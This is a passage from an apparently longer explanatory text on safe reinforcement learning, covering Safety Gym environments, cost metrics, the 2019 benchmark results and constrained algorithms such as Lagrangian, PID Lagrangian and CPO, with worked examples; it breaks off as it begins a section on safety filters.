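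All 18 environments contain hazards. The Goal environments add vases, the Push environments add pillars, and the Button environments add gremlins and wrong buttons. Level 2 environments are more crowded than level 1 environments. Goal1 has eight hazards and one vase in a 3 m by 3 m area, while Goal2 has ten of each in a 4 m by 4 m area. In Safety-Gymnasium, Push1 has two hazards and one pillar, and Push2 has four of each.

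The single vase in Goal1 and the single pillar in Push1 do not contribute to the cost signal. OpenAI's documentation explains that adding an object to an environment does not make it count as unsafe; the designer has to turn on a separate constraint. A robot can therefore push the vase around for a whole episode of Goal1 and still have a perfect safety record. In Goal2 the same behaviour is a violation. The agent senses vases the same way in both environments, so it can detect the different rule only through the cost signal.

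A policy trained in Goal1 can run in Goal2 without modification because the sensor readings have the same format in both. Ray and colleagues suggest using pairs like this to study how quickly an agent adapts when the task stays the same but the safety requirements change.

### Why the layout changes every episode

At the start of each episode, the program puts the robot and all the objects in new random positions. If the layout stayed fixed, an agent could hit hazards until it found one safe path and then repeat it from memory, without having to learn what its hazard lidar readings mean. Ray and colleagues thought earlier benchmarks, including the Atari games, had this weakness and required little or no generalisation from agents.

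The program places the objects one at a time. If an object lands too close to another, the program tries again, up to 100 times. If every attempt fails, it discards the whole layout and starts over. It also checks that the robot does not begin the episode violating a constraint, but it does not check that a safe route to the goal exists. This hardly matters in PointGoal1, because only a nearly perfect ring of all eight hazards could block every safe route to the goal.

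Each reset increases the environment's seed by 1, so two algorithms that begin with the same seed get the same sequence of random starting layouts.

Ray and colleagues did not set aside any layouts for testing, although their tools allow it. Because positions vary continuously, an agent will almost never see the same layout twice, so even its training episodes test whether it can handle a new arrangement. Within any one environment, though, the hazards' number, size and appearance on the lidar stay the same, so an agent that has learned to avoid them never has to recognise a new kind of danger.

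## How Safety Gym scores an agent and what the first results showed

A training run of 10 million steps in Safety Gym produces 10 million rewards and as many costs. Ray and colleagues summarise them in three measures:

- Final return is the average return per episode at the end of training.
- Final cost is the average cost per episode at the end of training. An agent passes if this is no higher than the budget *d*.
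- Cost rate is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps.

Final return and final cost describe the policy that comes out of training. Only the cost rate covers the exploration that produced it.

### The case for cost rate

Before 2019, some researchers compared the safety of training runs by plotting cost over time and judging by eye, preferring the curve with fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues favour counting, and they want the count to cover all of training, not just separate test episodes.

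"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" calls its choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and defends it against two alternatives. One is the total cost of a run, which makes runs of different lengths hard to compare. Cost rate makes the comparison easier by dividing total cost by the number of steps, but the paper admits that the rate can become low over a very long run despite a bad start. If an agent takes 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 0.1 after one million steps to 0.01 after ten million, even though the harm is the same.

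The other alternative is to add up only the cost above the budget. By that measure, an agent that takes 24 unsafe steps in every episode does as well as one that takes none. Ray and colleagues object that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk, so a measure of harm should include all cost. Cost rate is also easy to compare with the budget *d*. If episodes last *T* steps, the average cost per training episode was within budget exactly when cost rate × *T* ≤ *d*.

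The Safety Gym paper acknowledges one weakness of the cost rate. Suppose one agent has a cost of 25 in every episode, while another alternates between long spells at 0 and equally long spells at 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, but the second is clearly worse because nobody can rely on its behaviour from one week to the next.

Such swings turned out to be common. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw costs oscillate or overshoot in a majority of Safety Gym environments when they used the standard method of adjusting the penalty on cost. They scored training by the sum

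Σₖ max(0, *Cₖ* − *d*),

where *Cₖ* is the expected cost per episode after update *k*. The steady agent scores 0 on this measure, and the swinging agent adds 25 for every update it spends at a cost of 50. This is the kind of measure that Ray and colleagues had argued against a year earlier, and Joshua Achiam is an author of both papers. The two measures answer different questions. Cost rate tracks how much harm the agent did, and the sum of excesses tracks how well the algorithm kept to its limit.

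Several papers from 2026 report the excess in different ways. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports separately how often training episodes exceed the limit and by how much. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, gives the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget. In its task where a humanoid robot must run within a limit, all but one of the tested algorithms broke the budget during training, although all met it at the end. *CSPO* (2026) measures how often an agent breaks the limit and how quickly it recovers, but it counts violations only after the first 30% of training. This leaves out a period that matters for safe exploration, because an untrained agent is the most likely to break the limit.

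How long each violation lasts may matter too. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) measures this as the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, as a share of the episode, averaged over the worst tenth of training batches. On one of the paper's courses, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11, but in the last third of training the new measure was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. Episodes there last at most 50 steps, so these values correspond to unbroken violations of about 10 steps for CPO and about 25 for WCSAC.

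This measure can also mislead. The lowest value in that period, 0.19, came from an algorithm that had settled on driving the shortest route through the forbidden region. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading their measure together with the cost curve, which would reveal such behavior.

### What a passing score permits

A budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a cost rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. In the 2019 experiments, Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, so this rate allows 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million, which allows 2.5 million.

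A robot in PointGoal1 incurs a cost of about 20 each time it drives straight across a hazard. It could do this 12,500 times during training, or more than once per episode on average, and still stay within the cost limit.

An agent can pass without staying on budget throughout training, because the test applies only to the final cost. If an agent has a cost of 100 in each of its first 9,000 episodes and 25 in each of the last 1,000, it passes despite taking 925,000 unsafe steps, nearly four times the number that staying on budget would allow.

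Ray and colleagues did not present this budget as an acceptable rate of harm for a real robot. In his doctoral dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) writes that Safety Gym is useful for judging whether a learning procedure is well designed and well implemented, but not for judging whether a system is safe enough to deploy.

### Ranking agents

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the budget above every agent that exceeds it. Among agents that meet the budget and trained for the same number of steps, one dominates another if it does at least as well on both return and cost rate, and better on at least one of them.

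Suppose Anna's, Ben's and Carla's agents all pass. Anna's ends with a return of 15 and a cost rate of 0.03, and Ben's ends with 12 and 0.04, so Anna's dominates Ben's. Carla's has a return of 18 and a cost rate of 0.05. Neither Anna's nor Carla's dominates the other, because Carla's has the higher return, Anna's has the lower cost rate, and the rule doesn't specify how to weigh return against harm during training. David's agent has a return of 25 and a cost rate of 0.02, but it fails because its final cost is 26. It therefore ranks below the other three, even though it did the least harm per step while learning.

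These priorities are odd for a benchmark of safe exploration, because the rule disqualifies an agent for a small breach at the end of training but never for harm done earlier, however great. Ray and colleagues say that other comparison rules will suit other situations. A factory owner whose staff stand next to the robot during training, for example, would surely want a rule that counts harm done in that period.

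### Normalising the scores

Rewards and costs differ in scale between environments, so averaging raw scores would give some environments far more weight than others. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each score by the one that proximal policy optimization (PPO) achieves when it ignores costs. PPO is a popular method that improves a policy in small steps.

Let *R̄*, *C̄* and *ρ* be an agent's final return, final cost and cost rate in some environment, and let *R̄*₀, *C̄*₀ and *ρ*₀ be those of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. The normalised scores are:

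- return: *R̄* / *R̄*₀
- violation: max(0, *C̄* − *d*) / max(10⁻⁶, *C̄*₀ − *d*)
- cost rate: *ρ* / *ρ*₀

If PPO ends with a return of 20, a cost of 75 and a cost rate of 0.08, an agent with a return of 10, a cost of 30 and a cost rate of 0.04 scores 0.5 for return, 0.1 for violation and 0.5 for cost rate. The violation is 0.1 because the agent exceeds the budget by 5 and PPO by 50. The 10⁻⁶ is there only to prevent division by zero if PPO meets the budget.

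Violation cannot go below zero, so an agent cannot make up for a breach in one environment with extra caution in another. An average violation of zero means every run met the budget, though Ray and colleagues accept an average "within noise of zero".

The normalised cost rate is harder to interpret. In the example, the on-budget rate of 0.025 becomes 0.025/0.08, or about 0.31. In an environment where PPO has a cost rate of 0.2, the same on-budget rate becomes 0.125. Readers therefore can't tell from an average over many environments whether the typical training episode stayed within budget.

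### The 2019 experiment

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on all 18 environments that have constraints. PPO and the closely related trust region policy optimization (TRPO) do not use the costs. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty on cost that rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed to keep the agent within budget at every update.

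They trained each algorithm three times per environment with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's randomness, for a total of 270 runs. The budget was 25 in every run. Each update used a fresh batch of 30,000 steps for Point and Car, or 60,000 for Doggo. Because the full set takes so much computing, they suggest six environments, called SG6, for researchers with less computing power.

These were the average normalised scores at the end of training:

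| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |

OpenAI called the results preliminary when it released them. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned against treating the scores as the best each could do. Newer methods have since outperformed all five, so the table is best read as a record of the field in 2019.

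### How much return safety costs

The algorithms that ignored cost earned more than three times the return of their Lagrangian versions. Ray and colleagues conclude that reward and cost conflict, so learning to do the task well doesn't also make an agent safe. The gap widened in more crowded environments, with TRPO-Lagrangian earning 0.509 of PPO's return at level 1 and 0.153 at level 2.

The conflict between safety and return is real, but the table exaggerates it. An agent may lose return because the safe route is slow, or because its algorithm is bad at finding safe routes. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) separates these causes by comparing its algorithm, LAMBDA, trained with and without its safety term. In PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1, the safe version met the budget and earned as much return as the unsafe one. In these three environments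 at least, a good enough agent can avoid the hazards while losing little return, and much of the Lagrangian agents' loss in 2019 was avoidable.

### Why the simpler method won

CPO has a theoretical guarantee that each update will nearly satisfy the constraint, but it violated the constraint in almost every environment. Its average violation was 0.593, compared with 0.026 and 0.018 for the two Lagrangian methods, which have no such guarantee. This contradicted the paper that introduced CPO, whose first author, Achiam, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper.

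CPO cannot measure a new policy's true cost before trying it, so it constrains an estimate, called a surrogate, based on data from the current policy. In his dissertation, Achiam reports that the surrogate did stay within its limit, and infers that it approximated the true cost poorly. Lagrangian methods can recover from this kind of error because they raise the penalty if the cost the agent actually incurs is still too high.

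This result needs caution for two reasons. First, Ray and colleagues left out the learned predictor of failures that the original CPO experiments added to the cost, which gave the agent earlier warning. Second, CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method. It ranks below them because the ranking rule puts the budget first, which is right if the budget is a limit. But CPO was giving up safety for return, and the scores do not show what return it would have earned within the budget.

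The two Lagrangian methods are harder to rank. Over all 18 environments, TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate. On SG6, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.565 against 0.38. Its cost rate was also lower, at 0.322 against 0.323, but that difference is too small to be meaningful with three seeds per environment.

### Doggo did not learn to walk safely

The averages over all robots also conceal a complete failure. These are the normalised returns by robot:

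| Algorithm | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 |

A low final cost is a good result only if the agent also does its task. PPO-Lagrangian's violation on Doggo was just 0.021, among the lowest in the study, but its return was zero. A robot that stands still would earn the same return and usually touch nothing.

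CPO did get Doggo to move, with a violation of 1.065. It exceeded the budget by more than PPO, which wasn't trying to keep to one. (TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm that CPO builds on, was worse still at 1.513.)

Doggo learned to walk when costs didn't count, and the Lagrangian methods found safe policies with a reasonable return for Point in several environments. But no algorithm tested taught Doggo to walk and stay safe at the same time, probably because a robot that can't yet control its legs can most easily lower its cost by moving less, and then it never learns to walk. Ray and colleagues did not test this explanation.

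Within a year, Stooke and colleagues improved on the 2019 results by making the penalty respond faster, although they gave Doggo looser budgets, from 50 to 200. In 2022, a method called LAMBDA met the budget of 25 on all six SG6 tasks. In DoggoGoal1, it learned to walk in 2 million steps, with a return of 5.9 and a cost of 11.4. It made almost no progress in PointPush1, where it had to push a box to a goal. LAMBDA works from camera images, and the box blocked its view of the goal. It learned the task after As and colleagues made the box partly transparent.

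### Learning from violations without repeating them

All five algorithms in the 2019 study collect a fresh batch of experience, use it to update the policy, and then discard it. Ray and colleagues point out that this limits how far such methods can reduce harm. An agent that keeps no record of its collisions has to keep colliding to learn about them, and as it becomes safer, its batches contain fewer examples of danger to learn from.

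They suggested two remedies. An agent can keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on the same collision many times, or it can learn a model of its surroundings and train on simulated collisions, as LAMBDA does. After each real episode, LAMBDA trains on about 12 million simulated steps. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which also learns a model, reports rewards similar to LAMBDA's with 94.3% less cost on camera-based tasks, and a final cost of nearly zero.

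A replay buffer alone doesn't seem to be enough to make an agent safe. Eckel and colleagues compared three algorithms that use a replay buffer with two that don't, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. CPO had the lowest cost rate on all three, but on the Goal task this was because it learned almost nothing. Its return there was −0.36, against 25.73 for one of the replay methods. Still, the replay methods did not reliably become safer during training, and some had longer violations near the end than in the middle.

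How safe LAMBDA looks also depends heavily on whether one measures the rate of unsafe steps or the total. Its cost rate was above the budget of 0.025 on five of the six SG6 tasks and averaged 0.036, so it ran over budget for much of its training. But it trained so briefly that it took far fewer unsafe steps than an agent keeping exactly to the budget would have taken in the 2019 experiments. In PointGoal1, a cost rate of 0.034 over 1 million steps comes to 34,000 unsafe steps, compared with 250,000. In DoggoGoal1, the totals are 92,000 and 2.5 million. If each unsafe step injured somebody, the total would matter far more than the rate.

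## Algorithms that trade reward against cost during training

In the 2019 tests, the two Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the cost budget and constrained policy optimization (CPO) did not, although only CPO came with a guarantee. All three improve a policy in the same basic way but account for cost differently.

### Policy gradients

A policy gradient method runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, then adjusts the neural network to make actions that did better than usual more likely. It measures this with the advantage *A*(*s*, *a*), which is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* minus the expected return from following the policy in that state. To update the network's weights, the algorithm multiplies each action's advantage by the gradient of log π(*a*|*s*), where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy takes the action, and averages over the batch.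 The cost advantage *A_C* is defined in the same way, with cost in place of return. Suppose the delivery robot takes the shortcut on half its trips, so that its average return is 15 and its average cost is 50. The shortcut then has an advantage of 5 and a cost advantage of 50, while the safe route has −5 and −50, so an algorithm that ignores cost will make the shortcut more likely with every update.

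### The Lagrangian method

A Lagrangian method puts a price λ on each unit of cost and keeps changing the price. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate the average return, the average cost, and the advantages of the actions taken.
3. Improve the policy on return minus λ times cost, using *A* − λ*A_C* in place of *A*.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(cost − *d*)), where η is a small step size.

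PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian differ only in the third step, where the first uses PPO's update rule and the second uses TRPO's. With λ at 0.15, the shortcut in the example scores 5 − 0.15 × 50 = −2.5, so the robot now learns to take it less often.

The procedure is based on the problem max over policies of min over λ ≥ 0 of E[*R*] − λ(E[*C*] − *d*). If a policy is over budget, the minimum is minus infinity, because λ can grow without limit. If it is within budget, the minimum is E[*R*], because the second term is zero at the minimum. The policy that solves this problem therefore has the highest expected reward within the budget, and nobody has to know the right penalty beforehand.

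In the earlier two-route example, the robot's safe route gives a return of 10 at no cost, and the shortcut gives a return of 20 at a cost of 100. The budget is 25, η = 0.001, and λ starts at 0. We assume for simplicity that at each update the robot switches completely to whichever route scores higher, and takes the safe one in a tie.

| Update | λ | Route | Cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Shortcut | 100 | 0.075 |
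| 2 | 0.075 | Shortcut | 100 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | Safe | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | Safe | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | Safe (tie) | 0 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.075 | Shortcut | 100 | 0.15 |

λ rises above 0.1 after two batches on the shortcut, so the robot stops taking it. λ then falls because the robot incurs no cost, and by the sixth update the robot is taking the shortcut again. From the second update on, it takes the shortcut in one batch out of four indefinitely. Its cost averages 25 and its return 12.5, the same as the best policy. But every policy it runs either avoids the shortcut or exceeds the budget.

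Each update adds at least η(cost − *d*) to λ, so if λ starts at zero, the average cost over *K* updates is at most *d* + λ/(η*K*). As long as λ stays bounded, any excess over *d* shrinks towards zero as *K* grows. In the example, the average cost after 100 updates is 26.

An average over training doesn't help an owner who must deploy a single policy. If training stops after the fifth update, the robot never takes the shortcut, but if it stops after the sixth, the robot always does. The owner could instead keep all the policies and draw one at random for each trip, which is the mixed policy Miryoosefi and colleagues describe.

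### Why the swings persist

A neural network policy shifts gradually from one route to the other, but the cost still swings. Suppose each update changes the probability *p* of taking the shortcut by 0.001 × (10 − 100λ), and the robot starts at the ideal *p* of 0.25 with λ at 0. With no penalty on cost, *p* rises, and the cost rises to about 35. By then λ has reached 0.1, so *p* begins to fall. λ keeps growing while the cost is over budget, and peaks at about 0.2 just as the cost gets back to 25. The penalty is now too high, so the cost keeps falling, to about 15. The full cycle takes about 63 updates and then repeats.

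Stooke and colleagues recognised this pattern from control engineering. The usual rule for λ adds up past excesses, which engineers call integral control. A badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls, and they found the same lag between cost and λ when they trained Doggo, the four-legged robot, to press buttons.

In some problems the swings die out on their own. Stooke and colleagues start from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the policy's parameters move like a mass on a spring. How quickly the motion dies out depends on the curvature of the return and the cost. In the two-route example, both are straight lines in *p*, so they have no curvature and the swings don't die out.

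A very small η does not solve the problem because, as Stooke and colleagues point out, an agent may run many over-budget policies before the penalty takes full effect. Existing convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods nevertheless assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the paper that introduced CPO, Achiam, Held and colleagues tried a high starting λ of 1,000 in their simplest tasks. The agent kept to the limit but lost much of its return.

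They also argue that starting λ at a high value protects the agent only for a while, because λ falls as long as the agent stays within its cost limit. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when it learned to run. Running earned much more reward, so restraining the robot suddenly required a larger penalty, and the cost spiked before λ could rise enough.

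### Damping the swings with PID control

A driver who steers only by the sum of all past deviations from the lane will weave. It helps to react to the present deviation too, and to how fast it is growing. Engineers call a controller that combines all three a PID controller, for proportional, integral and derivative. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, *K_P*Δ + *K_I**I* + *K_D*∂).

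Here Δ is the current cost minus the budget, *I* is the running sum of Δ, held at zero or above, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Each of the three constants sets the strength of one term. When *K_P* and *K_D* are zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method with *K_I* in place of η.

In the gradual version of the two-route example, a *K_P* of 0.02 is enough to stop the swings. The cost peaks at about 29 instead of 35 and then settles at 25 without dropping below it, because λ now rises as soon as the cost does and falls as the cost falls. The integral term is still necessary because Δ, and therefore the proportional term, is zero at the ideal policy, so only the accumulated sum can hold λ at 0.1.

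Stooke and colleagues tested the method on PPO, using a network with some memory of earlier steps. In DoggoButton1, with budgets from 50 to 200, cost swung throughout training under the ordinary method, and adding the proportional term damped the swings while keeping a good return. In DoggoGoal2, with a budget of 50, they varied *K_I* over several orders of magnitude. A large enough *K_I* also stopped the swings under the ordinary method, but the return fell. Their plots of λ showed that this happened because a large *K_I* made λ jump between its extremes from one update to the next, so the agent alternated between being nearly free to ignore cost and nearly forbidden to pursue reward. With the proportional term, λ held fairly steady and the agent could work on its task at every update.

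They repeated the comparison in four environments, averaging four runs for each setting. In all four, the proportional term reduced the total excess over budget for every *K_I* below about 0.1. In DoggoButton1, the derivative term also removed the overshoot and slowed the rise in cost towards the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

The multiplier needed also depends on the units of reward. If the delivery robot's designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same, but λ has to pass 1 before the robot leaves the shortcut. With η at 0.001, that takes 14 batches on the shortcut instead of two. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's gradient to the same length as the reward's. With this correction, learning in PointGoal1 was almost identical whether they divided the rewards by 10, left them unchanged or multiplied them by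 10.

*Saute RL* (2022), which introduced a method described below, compared PID control with TRPO-Lagrangian and found no significant difference, even after much tuning. On a task where the Car robot drives to a goal, the PID version had a lower average cost during training, 13.7 against 16.7, but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, against at least 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian. This is compatible with the more favorable result above, because PID control corrects a multiplier that responds badly, and there is little to gain where the ordinary multiplier already responds well.

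*CSPO*, from 2026, adds another quick-acting term to λ only while the agent is over budget. The term's size depends on how steeply cost changes with the network's weights. If the delivery robot's cost is 35, it is 10 over budget, and since cost changes by 100 per unit of *p*, the nearest safe policy is 0.1 away in *p*. The term is sized to move the policy a set fraction of that distance. The steeper the cost, the less the policy has to move, and a bigger change would overshoot. Because the term is zero when the agent is within budget, it doesn't change the solution of the original problem.

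### Constrained policy optimization

CPO tries to prevent the policy from exceeding its cost budget. At each update, it keeps a surrogate estimate of the new policy's cost within that budget.

To calculate the surrogate, CPO takes the old policy's measured cost and adds the cost advantages of the actions that the new policy would choose, in the states that the old policy visited. The result is accurate only if the new policy visits much the same states as the old one. CPO therefore keeps each update inside a trust region, a limit δ on the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. (The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.)

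Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a network with thousands of weights, so CPO simplifies it. Let *x* be the change in the weights, *g* the gradient of return, *b* the gradient of cost, and *c* the measured cost minus the budget. CPO then looks for the *x* that

maximises *g*ᵀ*x* subject to *c* + *b*ᵀ*x* ≤ 0 and ½*x*ᵀ*Hx* ≤ δ.

The first condition approximates cost as linear near the current policy. In the second, the matrix *H* measures how strongly each change of weights alters the policy's behaviour. With a single constraint, the solution has a formula containing a multiplier like λ, which CPO recomputes at every update instead of carrying over. A line search then shortens the step if the full step would break the limits, as estimated from the batch.

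When no step inside the trust region can bring the predicted cost under the budget, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and uses the whole trust region to reduce cost.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the shortcut with probability *p* = 0.5, and the trust region lets *p* change by at most 0.1 per update. The budget allows a *p* of at most 0.25, which the first two updates can't reach, so they are recovery steps to 0.4 and then 0.3. The third update sets *p* to 0.25, which gives the highest return within the budget. With exact estimates, CPO stays at this best policy because each later update gives 0.25 again, while the ordinary Lagrangian method keeps oscillating around it.

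### What the guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one such update can exceed the budget. If the update solves the trust region problem exactly, the new policy's discounted cost is at most

*d* + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state.

The bound is very loose. With the common choices δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 and a modest ε of 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of a whole episode cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and the agent would hardly learn. Achiam and colleagues knew that steps with a full guarantee would be too small to be useful, and they presented CPO as a practical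 approximation to them.

The approximation worked in the CPO paper's own experiments, in which simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept close to the cost limit in every task. The Lagrangian method used for comparison usually met the limit by the end of training, but went over it or stayed well below it along the way. In tests of fixed penalties on the four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

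In most of these tasks, CPO used a learned predictor of failures, which Ray and colleagues later left out. The predictor gave CPO a safety margin and made sudden costs gradual, so a linear approximation fit them better. Achiam and colleagues reported that CPO nearly met the limit even without the predictor.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three sources of error in CPO's calculations: CPO estimates everything from a limited sample of episodes, approximates curved functions with linear and quadratic ones, and only approximates the inverse of *H*, which is too big to compute directly. The sampling error alone can be large. A batch for Point or Car held 30 episodes, so if the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 50, the average has a standard error of about 9, more than a third of the budget.

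CPO probably stayed above its cost limit on Safety Gym because the surrogate, which Achiam blamed for the failure, erred in a consistent direction, whereas random errors should cancel out over many updates. For example, the real cost after each update might be 20 higher than the surrogate predicts, perhaps because a policy that has become better at reaching goals also passes more hazards. An update meant to lower the cost from 45 to 25 would then leave it at 45, and so would every later update. A Lagrangian method would keep increasing λ in this situation. CPO instead computes its multiplier from scratch at each update, which avoids the swings of Lagrangian methods but leaves it unable to correct a persistent error.

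### Four other ways to enforce the limit

FOCOPS, the method that Zhang, Vuong and Ross propose, avoids CPO's approximations of the curves and of the matrix. It first asks what the best new policy would be if the policy could be any rule at all, not just one that the network can represent. The answer has a simple form:

π*(*a*|*s*) ∝ π(*a*|*s*) exp((*A* − λ*A_C*)/τ).

The new probability of an action is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the action's advantage minus the penalty for cost. A smaller τ makes the change larger. For the robot that takes the shortcut half the time, a λ of 0.15 and a τ of 5 reduce the probability to about 27%. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate this ideal policy, using only ordinary gradients. It did better than CPO in simulated locomotion tasks, but it still has the sampling error, and in practice it adjusts λ by the same rule as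 a Lagrangian method.

P3O returns to a fixed penalty but applies it only to cost above the budget. In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove that a large enough finite penalty then gives the same solution as the constraint. In the two-route example, with a penalty κ on the excess, the robot maximises 10 + 10*p* − κ max(0, 100*p* − 25). This total rises until *p* reaches 0.25, where the penalty starts, and then falls if κ is above 0.1. Any such κ makes 0.25 the best choice, whereas no fixed penalty on the whole cost could make it the only best choice. The designer still has to pick a large enough κ without knowing the threshold, and a very large one can make the agent overcautious when its estimates are noisy. P3O also drops the explicit trust region and limits its updates as PPO does, by removing the incentive to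 change an action's probability by more than a set proportion.

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) uses no multiplier or penalty. If the estimated cost is within the budget plus a small tolerance, it takes a step to improve return. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce cost. If each step moves *p* by 0.05 and the tolerance is zero, the delivery robot's *p* ends up alternating between 0.25 and 0.3, and its cost between 25 and 30. CRPO has little to tune, but it repeatedly exceeds its budget while learning to use it.

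Sauté RL changes the problem so that any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. It requires each episode's total cost to stay within a limit with probability one, and it lets the agent observe its remaining budget. Once the budget runs out, a low fixed value replaces the reward. Unlike a policy that does not know its remaining budget, the agent can learn to take more risk with 20 units left than with one.

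In the Car task mentioned above, Sauté RL had an average cost of 0.22 during training, compared with 16.75 for CPO. Its task score was only slightly lower, at 2.81 against 2.91. The comparison somewhat favors Sauté RL, because the other methods only had to keep their average cost within a budget. At least 99% of Sauté RL's episodes had no cost, so the rest must have had an average cost of 22 or more.

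### Two methods from 2026

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026), a violation of size *c* multiplies the agent's reward at that step and all its later rewards by e^(−*kc*). With *k* at 0.2, the value used in the walking experiments, a violation of size 1 removes about 18% of all the reward still to come. The agent loses more when it expects more reward, so it learns to avoid violations without a separate multiplier that must be adjusted in response to the cost.

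The new method was tested against EWA, a specialised method that keeps adjusting a penalty on effort. Each had to make a simulated human body with 90 muscles walk without overloading its joints or striking the ground too hard. They learned about equally natural gaits. At its best, the new method matched human movement over 62.9% of the gait cycle, and EWA matched it over 64.6%. But the new method reached its best result after 21 million steps, while EWA took 90 million. These results are peaks of noisy curves from three runs per method, so the ratio between the step counts is rough, although the new method's training was also visibly steadier.

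On Safety Gymnasium, the later version of Safety Gym, results depended on the task. In PointGoal, one version of the method exceeded the cost budget of 25 after 1 million steps, but after 3 million its cost was 23.3 and its return was 18.1. In CarButton, with *k* held constant, it either missed the budget or lost most of its return. Milosevic and colleagues had predicted difficulty with CarButton because their method does not count costs against a total. They show that it can replace a budget only if the probability of a large total cost falls in a particular way as the total grows, which does not happen in CarButton.

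Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, keep the Lagrangian method but use a diffusion model as the policy. Most agents that control robots choose each action from a bell curve centred on a single preferred action. If a pillar is straight ahead and the robot could pass it on either side, the curve's centre may fall between the two good actions and point the robot at the pillar. A diffusion policy refines random noise into an action over several steps, so it can represent both good actions without including those in between.

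The combination needs a further change to work, because each refinement step follows the slope of return minus λ times cost, so errors in the cost estimate and jumps in λ directly disturb the actions. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a quadratic penalty near and above the cost limit, which smooths the slope without changing the best policy. They also average several separate estimates of cost. Their method, ALGD, met the limit on every task they tried, both in Safety Gym and in a set of simulated robots with speed limits, and its returns matched or came close to those of the best alternatives. It needed far fewer steps than PPO-Lagrangian because it reuses old experience. Adding the quadratic penalty to an agent with an ordinary bell-curve policy did not consistently improve results, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the more flexible policy.

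### Nothing is unsafe until it has happened

The delivery robot took the shortcut for two batches before λ was high enough to stop it. Starting with a higher λ would have helped only after the first unsafe step, because λ multiplies a cost estimate that the agent learns from its own experience. Before that step, every action has a cost advantage of zero. The other methods have the same limitation. Before any violation, CPO's cost gradient is zero, P3O has no excess to penalise, and Sauté RL's budget is untouched. ALGD stores past violations to learn more from each one, but it cannot do this until a violation has occurred.

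This matters little in Safety Gym, where an untrained robot runs into hazards within its first few episodes and soon has plenty of examples, but it matters a great deal when harm is rare and serious. Suppose the designer sets a separate limit of one injury per million episodes. An agent that injures people at ten times that rate has about a 90% chance of injuring no one in 10,000 episodes, which is how long Point and Car trained in the 2019 experiments. Its measured cost would then be zero throughout, so λ would stay at zero and the agent would appear to meet the limit. To prevent the first injury, the designer needs a way to identify dangerous actions that doesn't rely on the agent's own record of costs.

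## Overriding unsafe actions before they are taken

A safety filter checks every action that the policy proposes before the machine carries it out. At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A checker predicts what the action would lead to.
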